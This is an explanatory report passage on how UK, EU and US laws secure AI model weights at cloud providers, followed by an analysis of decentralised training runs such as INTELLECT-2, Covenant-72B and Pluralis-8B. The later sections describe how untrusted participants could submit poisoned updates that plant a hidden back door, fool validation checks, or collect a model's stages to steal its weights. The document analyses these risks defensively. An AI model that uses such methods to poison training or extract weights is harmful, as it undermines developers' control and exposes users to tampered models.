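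The British regime applied to no companies in its first year because the Treasury hadn't designated any. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained about this and asked the Treasury to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The same month, according to Business Quarter, the British regulators signed an agreement with the EU authorities to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers. The agreement should help Britain learn from inspections under DORA, but British regulators can't enforce EU recommendations.

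Outside finance, British regulations from 2018 require cloud companies to take proportionate security measures and to notify the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of an incident with a substantial impact. Fines can reach £17 million. The regulations don't cover companies that only run data centres.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend Britain's rules to data centres and managed service providers, and require a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a full one within 72, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. Providers would also have to identify and notify customers likely to have been harmed by an incident. Breaches that haven't yet interrupted a service would have to be reported too, which matters because a model's weights can be stolen without interrupting anything. As introduced, the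 bill would raise the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover where that amount exceeds £17 million.

The UK bill would cover most data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Each accelerator and its share of the server use about 1.5 kilowatts, so fewer than 700 accelerators would reach that threshold, and nearly any site built to train large models would qualify. But a single server with eight accelerators, using about 12 kilowatts, can hold a model with a trillion weights. An amendment proposed by Baroness Kidron in the House of Lords would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A small site with valuable weights might still not qualify, because stealing a copy of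 them doesn't interrupt any service people use.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill isn't law yet. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. NCC Group (*What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today*, 2026) expects it to become law in early 2027. Most of its duties need further regulations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects them to take effect only around 2028.

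A larger change may come later in Britain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government's October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers haven't said whether they want lawsuits, legal duties on suppliers or both. But unlike the laws on incident reporting, it addresses the mismatch between who can prevent a breach and who suffers from it, as when hackers used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read customers' email in 2023.

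### American duties on developers

The United States has no federal law that sets a general security standard for cloud companies, and the best-known duty to protect model weights comes from a California law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by insiders.

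The law lets developers decide how much protection to provide and mainly requires them to be honest about it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could therefore copy an unreleased model and use it secretly for years without the developer having to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for any company large enough to face it.

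SB 53 applies to Google as the developer of Gemini, but not as a supplier of computing to Anthropic, and it doesn't apply to a neocloud that only rents out chips. In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the computing those customers were using.

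### American duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies take on most of their federal security duties by selling to the government. Agencies normally use only cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a review based on the same NIST catalogue as the SL5 draft. The provider must then keep monitoring its systems and report incidents within an hour of identifying them. Defence contractors must report attacks on military information within 72 hours and choose clouds that meet a standard comparable to FedRAMP's.

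A provider that fails to meet the requirements can lose its authorisation. If it knowingly lies about its security to get paid, it can owe the government three times the damages. These rules are meant for the government's data, and they protect a private developer's model weights only if the weights are stored in the same systems. Hyperscalers usually sell the government separate regions or services, so other customers may benefit little.

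In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out cloud infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify who their foreign customers are. These companies would have had to collect and keep customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

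The proposal rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one that contained the AI reporting rule. The other, from 2021, still allows identity checks, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

Congress has concentrated on chips. American export controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced accelerator to China, but they do much less to restrict a Chinese company that rents the same accelerator in Malaysia over the internet. Since May 2025 the Commerce Department has warned providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for certain military or weapons purposes, though a provider that doesn't ask may not know.

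The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such access directly, but the department would still have to write rules before anything was banned. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and then lapsed. This one will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

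The "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 was probably the closest any US federal rule has come to requiring cloud companies to protect model weights specifically. It would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control and required some data centre operators to meet detailed security conditions. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

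### Cloud companies as checkpoints

All these proposals would regulate cloud companies somewhat like banks, which must know their customers and report suspicious payments. There is a good case for this. Five companies owned about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so rules for a few providers could cover most of it. A provider also knows how many accelerators each customer rents and can switch them off.

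Very large training runs are hard to hide from a provider. Suppose an accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one accelerator

That is about 29,000 accelerators for 100 days, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour each. A salesperson will almost certainly have met this customer, and checking who owns it would cost very little by comparison.

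The cost objection is much stronger against checking every customer. The 2024 proposal concerned only foreign customers, but a provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking them all. If each check cost $5, a provider with two million small accounts would pay $10 million, mostly to check people who rent a web server. Checking only customers who rent at least, say, 1,000 accelerators would avoid nearly all of that expense, but it would miss hackers, who need few machines and were the original reason for the 2021 order.

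Privacy is a more serious problem. Identity records are worth stealing, and a provider that must report what its customers train has to monitor their work. This conflicts with confidential computing, which is designed to keep the provider from seeing that work. The conflict is smaller if the law requires providers to report only what they already know, such as who pays, how many machines the customer uses and for how long. Those facts suggest that a customer may be training a large model, but they don't reveal whether the work is for a vaccine or a weapon.

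Customers can also evade the checks. A front company can pass an identity check with genuine papers. The criminals in the Storm-2139 case used the keys of real paying customers, who would have passed. A customer can split a large order among five providers, so that each sees only a $28 million job and can't work out the total without the others' records. A customer can also go to a provider in a country with no such rules, in which case American companies would lose business and the customer would still get the computing.

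Splitting a training run is technically hard, however, and a front company that spends $139 million leaves records. The evidence therefore favours narrow checks on the largest customers rather than monitoring of everyone, with records that providers keep for several years and a government office that can combine them. Identity checks are meant to protect the public from customers, and even perfect ones wouldn't improve a tenant's security. DORA and NIS2 cover that separate problem by protecting customers from providers' failures. A government could adopt either kind of rule without the other. The EU currently has mostly the second kind, and the United States has piecemeal rules that amount to neither.

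### Which laws reach the weights

Only the AI Act and SB 53 regulate the model itself, and both impose duties on its developer. The other laws cover weights indirectly, when the weights are a customer's data, part of a service that a bank relies on, or a file from which someone could extract personal details. A neocloud that holds the only copy of a start-up's unreleased model must therefore protect it mainly because NIS2 or a contract requires good security in general, though in the United States it may be bound only by the contract.

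| Law in force | Whom it binds | What they must protect | Whom they must tell, and how fast | Maximum penalty | Reach to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: customers | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Their own services and data | Supervisor within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and 24 hours of noticing it, then at 72 hours and a month | Varies by country | Indirect |
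| DORA: providers | 19 critical suppliers | Services to financial companies | Affected financial companies, promptly | 1% of average daily turnover per day for six months, only for obstructing oversight | Indirect |
| NIS2 | Medium and large cloud and data centre companies | Their systems and services | Authority within 24 hours, 72 hours and then a month; customers without undue delay, where appropriate | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Indirect, as customers' data |
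| GDPR, EU and British versions | Processors, including most cloud companies | Personal data | Customer without undue delay; the customer tells the regulator within 72 hours | €10 million (£8.7 million in Britain) or 2% of turnover | Only if they contain personal data |
| AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | AI Office without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Direct, through the developer |
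| British network security regulations, 2018 | Cloud companies | Their systems and services | Information Commissioner within 72 hours | £17 million | Indirect |
| British critical third-party regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Services to financial companies | Regulators and affected companies without undue delay | No fine, but a possible ban on serving financial companies | Indirect |
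| SB 53, California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Unreleased weights, as their own frameworks describe (largest developers only) | State emergency office within 15 days; an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Direct, through the developer |
| US federal contract rules | Cloud companies and contractors that sell to the government | Government data | Agencies within 1 hour under FedRAMP; Defense Department within 72 hours | Loss of authorisation, and triple damages for false claims | Indirect |

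## Training a model on machines scattered across the internet

Security laws in Europe and America put duties on companies, such as banks, cloud providers and AI developers. In decentralised training, a project trains a model on machines owned by many strangers, who join over the internet and leave when they like. Supporters hope this will let groups without a data centre build large models, but it also removes the company that would normally guard the building, patch the servers and answer for a breach.

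### A model trained with strangers' machines

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used such a network in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2. The company started with QwQ-32B, a finished model with 32 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had published, and tried to improve its mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

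*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model using contributors' machines and a trusted cluster of accelerators. The contributors' machines downloaded the current weights and attempted problems. Validators checked the attempts, and the trusted cluster used the accepted ones to update the weights. Relay servers then sent the new weights to the contributors. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster.

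Anyone with a suitable machine could join. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports more than 800 machines. The paper thanks 18 contributors, mostly by online nickname, so some probably supplied many machines each.

Each new set of weights was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to send out. In the main run, it took another 29 minutes to receive enough checked attempts for the next update. The trusted cluster hardly had to wait, because contributors used weights two or more updates old. In smaller tests, training on attempts from weights up to four updates old had worked as well as training on attempts from the latest weights.

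The model improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and on a programming test from 66.1% to 67.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. It also didn't learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims. Jaghouar and colleagues think large gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that the arrangement works, though only weak evidence that it produces better models. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

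### Synchronising less often

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because each attempt at a problem is independent of the others. Training a model from scratch is harder to spread out. Normally, each machine uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and all the machines average their changes before the next step. This averaging takes very little time inside a data centre, but over the internet the machines would spend most of their time waiting for it to finish.

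Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that makes the machines average less often. A "site" here can be one server or a whole data centre:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of "inner" steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. This is the "outer" step.
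5. Every site starts again from the updated weights.

If M sites start from weights θ, and site m ends its inner steps with weights θₘ, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Subtracting Δ from θ in the outer step would give the plain average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model.

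Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, stored at one byte each. Sending these 80 billion bits over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 80 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds of computing and the sites synchronise after every step, each step takes 100 seconds in total, and 100 steps take 2 hours 47 minutes. Synchronising once every 100 steps cuts that to 35 minutes, because the sites send the weights only once.

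| Connection | Share of time computing: synchronising every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 20% | 96% | 99% |
| 60 megabits per second (a typical home upload speed) | 1.5% | 60% | 88% |

This calculation assumes that the link always runs at full speed, that all sites are equally fast and that no site computes while sending. It also counts the data only once, although each site has to both send its changes and receive the average. Doubling the transfer time would lower the 96% to 93%.

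The largest simplification is the assumption that 100 steps taken separately teach the model as much as 100 steps taken together. According to Epoch AI, sites can take up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one data centre to produce an equally good model. That extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, and newer methods may do better. *SPICE* (2026), for example, limits the loss by having each machine exchange fewer weights with more partners.

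DiLoCo also leaves the peak network load unchanged, because every site still sends everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

### The largest run of 2026

Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI published in March, appears to be the largest decentralised training run of 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion word fragments (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At least 70 participants took part, though the system used updates from no more than 20 in any round.

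In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, over connections that uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second. They could exchange updates this quickly because each sent only one weight change in every 64, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Sending all 64 changes at 32 bits each would take 2,048 bits instead of 14, or 146 times as much. Each participant kept a record of what it hadn't sent and added most of it to later updates.

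Few of these participants are likely to have been hobbyists, because each needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, and 80.6% on a test of common sense, compared with 84.3% for Meta's.

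A common estimate of the computing in a training run is six operations for each weight in use and each word fragment:

| Run | Weights | Word fragments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, an open network | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, an open network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin, on donated accelerators | 535 billion, of which 23 billion at a time | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
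| Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025 | | | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B fits that estimate. The computing used for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so the newest models have probably used several thousand times as much as the largest decentralised runs.

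Decentralised runs have grown faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. But that trend would put the largest decentralised run at about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Growth has therefore slowed, unless someone is running a much larger one without disclosing it.

The internet has enough machines for larger runs. Epoch AI calculates that at its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The equipment that runs Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, which would buy a frontier-scale data centre. Epoch AI therefore thinks networks have room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doubts that they will match the frontier this decade.

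The Marin run shows how much easier it is to get computing from one rich donor than from many scattered participants. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife. If the run goes to plan, the gift will provide about five times as much computing as all of Covenant's participants combined.

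### When nobody vouches for the machines

A participant paid for each result can submit made-up results or run a smaller model than the one assigned. A saboteur can send a poisoned update, which might make the model give bad advice whenever a chosen phrase appears. Anyone who holds a full copy of the weights can keep it, and participants can usually read the prompts their machines answer.

INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B largely avoided the problems of theft and exposed prompts because their training material was public and the companies that trained them published the finished weights. A company that wants to train on hospital records, or keep its model to itself, can't avoid these problems the same way. Confidential computing would help less on volunteers' machines than in a data centre, because a volunteer has all the access needed for the known physical attacks.

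Contributors also take a risk. In the INTELLECT-2 run, their machines executed programs that the model had written, to check whether the programs passed tests. Prime Intellect isolated these programs from the rest of the machine, but expected harder programming tasks to need stronger isolation.

### The checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to repeat a participant's work on a trusted machine. Repeating all of it would normally take as much trusted computing as the participants had contributed, so using their machines would save nothing. Jaghouar and colleagues reduced the amount of checking by testing only a random sample. They also used the fact that a model writes one word fragment at a time but can process a finished text all at once, so checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than writing it.

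Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so requiring a worker's results to match a validator's exactly would fail honest workers. INTELLECT-2 therefore used TOPLOC, which makes a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results at every 32nd word fragment. A validator recalculates those results and accepts small rounding differences, but rejects the larger ones that an altered or compressed model causes. Making the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%.

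A matching fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it to get the fingerprint. Validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each word, since text from another model contains too many unlikely words. To stop workers from picking easy problems, the system calculated each worker's problems from its address. Validators also rejected answers that ended where the model had assigned a probability of 10% or less to stopping. These rules block cheats that people had anticipated, but a worker might still write several honest answers and submit the one it preferred, which could bias the training without failing any test.

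An update to the weights is harder to check, because repeating one of Covenant's would take 20 minutes of training on eight accelerators. Covenant's validator applied some of the updates to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. If an update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, the validator gave it a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. An update could pass this test if it improved ordinary predictions but also planted a response to a rare phrase.

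Covenant also limited the size of updates. If 19 participants each send an update of size 1 and an attacker sends one of size 1,000, the attacker supplies 98% of the total. Scaling every update to the median size cuts that to 5%. This doesn't stop an attacker who sends poisoned updates of normal size, or one who poses as 10 of the 20 participants.

A financial stake gives participants a reason to be honest even when nobody is checking. In the INTELLECT-2 run, a worker whose results failed lost money and its place in the network. Suppose validators check a fraction p of results, cheating on one saves a worker an amount g, and getting caught costs it S. Cheating doesn't pay if:

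p × S > (1 − p) × g

With p at 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times what a cheater saves. A penalty that large is easy to arrange for someone who cheats to save electricity. But a saboteur may value a poisoned model far more than the deposit, and large deposits also keep out honest people with little money.

Epoch AI considers these trust problems important but solvable, and less of an obstacle to large runs than slow connections. That seems right about whether the model will learn, but it is less reassuring about poisoning. A well-hidden back door wouldn't lower the model's test scores, so the success of these runs is weak evidence that nobody tampered with them.

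### Splitting a model so that nobody holds all of it

Pluralis Research, another company in this field, tries to protect weights by giving each participant only part of the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs. They split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage, ran it on the previous stage's results and returned the output. Separate programs that held no weights passed the results between stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre.

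Pluralis could have put the whole model together, although the paper claims that no single party holds the full weights. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on cloud servers, averaged the copies of each of the five middle stages on its own machines, and saved checkpoints for newcomers to download. The claim fits the contributors better, because they could join only the middle stages.

Splitting also protects less well against someone with several machines. If the system assigned each new machine to a random middle stage, an attacker who wanted one in every stage would need, on average:

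5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4 machines

Pluralis sends newcomers to the stages that most need them, which changes the number of machines an attacker would need but doesn't remove the problem. The attacker would still lack the first and last stages, though training replacements might cost much less than training the whole model. If Pluralis let contributors into all seven stages, about 18 machines would be enough to obtain every stage.

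Pluralis has proposed an extension, Unextractable Protocol Models, which keeps changing the stages in step so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. This should stop one machine from collecting the model a stage at a time. It seems less useful against an attacker who has a machine in every stage at once.

A split model can also answer questions, but slowly. Pluralis set a limit of 80 milliseconds for a message's round trip to a contributor. With seven stages, each word fragment could take 0.56 seconds in transit, and a 300-word answer of about 400 fragments would take almost four minutes. Processing many answers at once would raise the total output, but each user would still wait. Splitting the model also doesn't hide the prompt, because the first stage receives the text itself and someone at a later stage may be able to reconstruct it from the intermediate results.

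Serving a model is much easier to spread across machines if each one can hold the whole model, because the machines needn't communicate with one another. The INTELLECT-2 contributors ran the model this way when attempting problems. But every machine then has all the weights and can read the prompts it answers.

### Who owes the security duty

"Distributed training" can refer to three arrangements, which differ in who is in charge. In one, a single company links its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers had already trained several frontier models this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that this is attractive because few places can supply several gigawatts, but a company can build smaller data centres near power stations with spare capacity.

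Linking sites loosely also limits the damage from faults. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The system spent 40% of its time on useful work when all the chips had to work in step, and 86% when they were divided into 16 groups that could continue without one another.

The developer and the companies that rent it computing still owe the same security duties, but at every site and on the links between sites. Training across several sites conflicts with the strictest protection for model weights, because the SL5 draft requires everything that handles the weights to be in one building.

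On a rental marketplace such as Vast.ai, owners list their machines and set prices, and the marketplace handles the payments. The owners include professional data centres and private individuals. The tenant has an account with the marketplace, but the owner controls the hardware. The marketplace can vet owners, label the professional ones and expel those who cheat, but it can't patch or guard a machine in somebody's house. European security rules for cloud companies generally apply only to medium-sized and larger businesses, so they probably don't cover a person who rents out four GPUs. A tenant with valuable weights should therefore find out who owns the machine and what that owner has promised, rather than rely on the marketplace's reputation.

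All three projects described here had a gatekeeper, although in principle nobody is in charge of an open network, where participants offer their machines to a shared project. Prime Intellect's central software invited machines and gave them tasks, Covenant's validator selected whose updates counted, and Pluralis issued short-lived credentials that it could decline to renew. A court or regulator could order any of these organisers to exclude a participant or stop the run, but the organiser couldn't repair a contributor's computer or recall weights it had already published.

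If a network trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B, the EU's AI Act would require whoever put the model on the market to secure its physical infrastructure. That infrastructure might be spread across hundreds of homes and rented servers. Avraham and colleagues hope eventually to remove central coordination. If they succeed, it will be unclear who must report a breach, who must warn the participants and who can stop the training.

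DiLoCo also weakens rules that rely on cloud companies to carry out checks, because it makes it easier to split the computing for training one model among several providers. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit the size of model that such rules can reliably cover.

### Does any of this reduce concentration?

Training across one company's own sites probably increases concentration, because it lets the largest developers grow beyond the power available at one site. Marketplaces add sellers and give small tenants an alternative when the large clouds are full or expensive, but they are much less useful to a developer that needs tens of thousands of accelerators with fast links between them.

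Open networks bring in more owners of machines but still rely on a few suppliers. Covenant's participants exchanged every update through Cloudflare's storage service, so if it failed, they could train alone for a while but couldn't combine their work. Cloudflare also protected the addresses through which INTELLECT-2's machines received instructions. The networks seem to have run mainly on Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in Nvidia's drivers could affect contributors in many countries at once, and no operator could make them install the fix.

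Publishing a model's weights does more to reduce a business's dependence on one provider than training the model on scattered machines does. Any cloud company with suitable machines can run INTELLECT-2, so a business that uses it can change provider and keep the same model. The same is true of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba published before Prime Intellect's volunteers began training INTELLECT-2.
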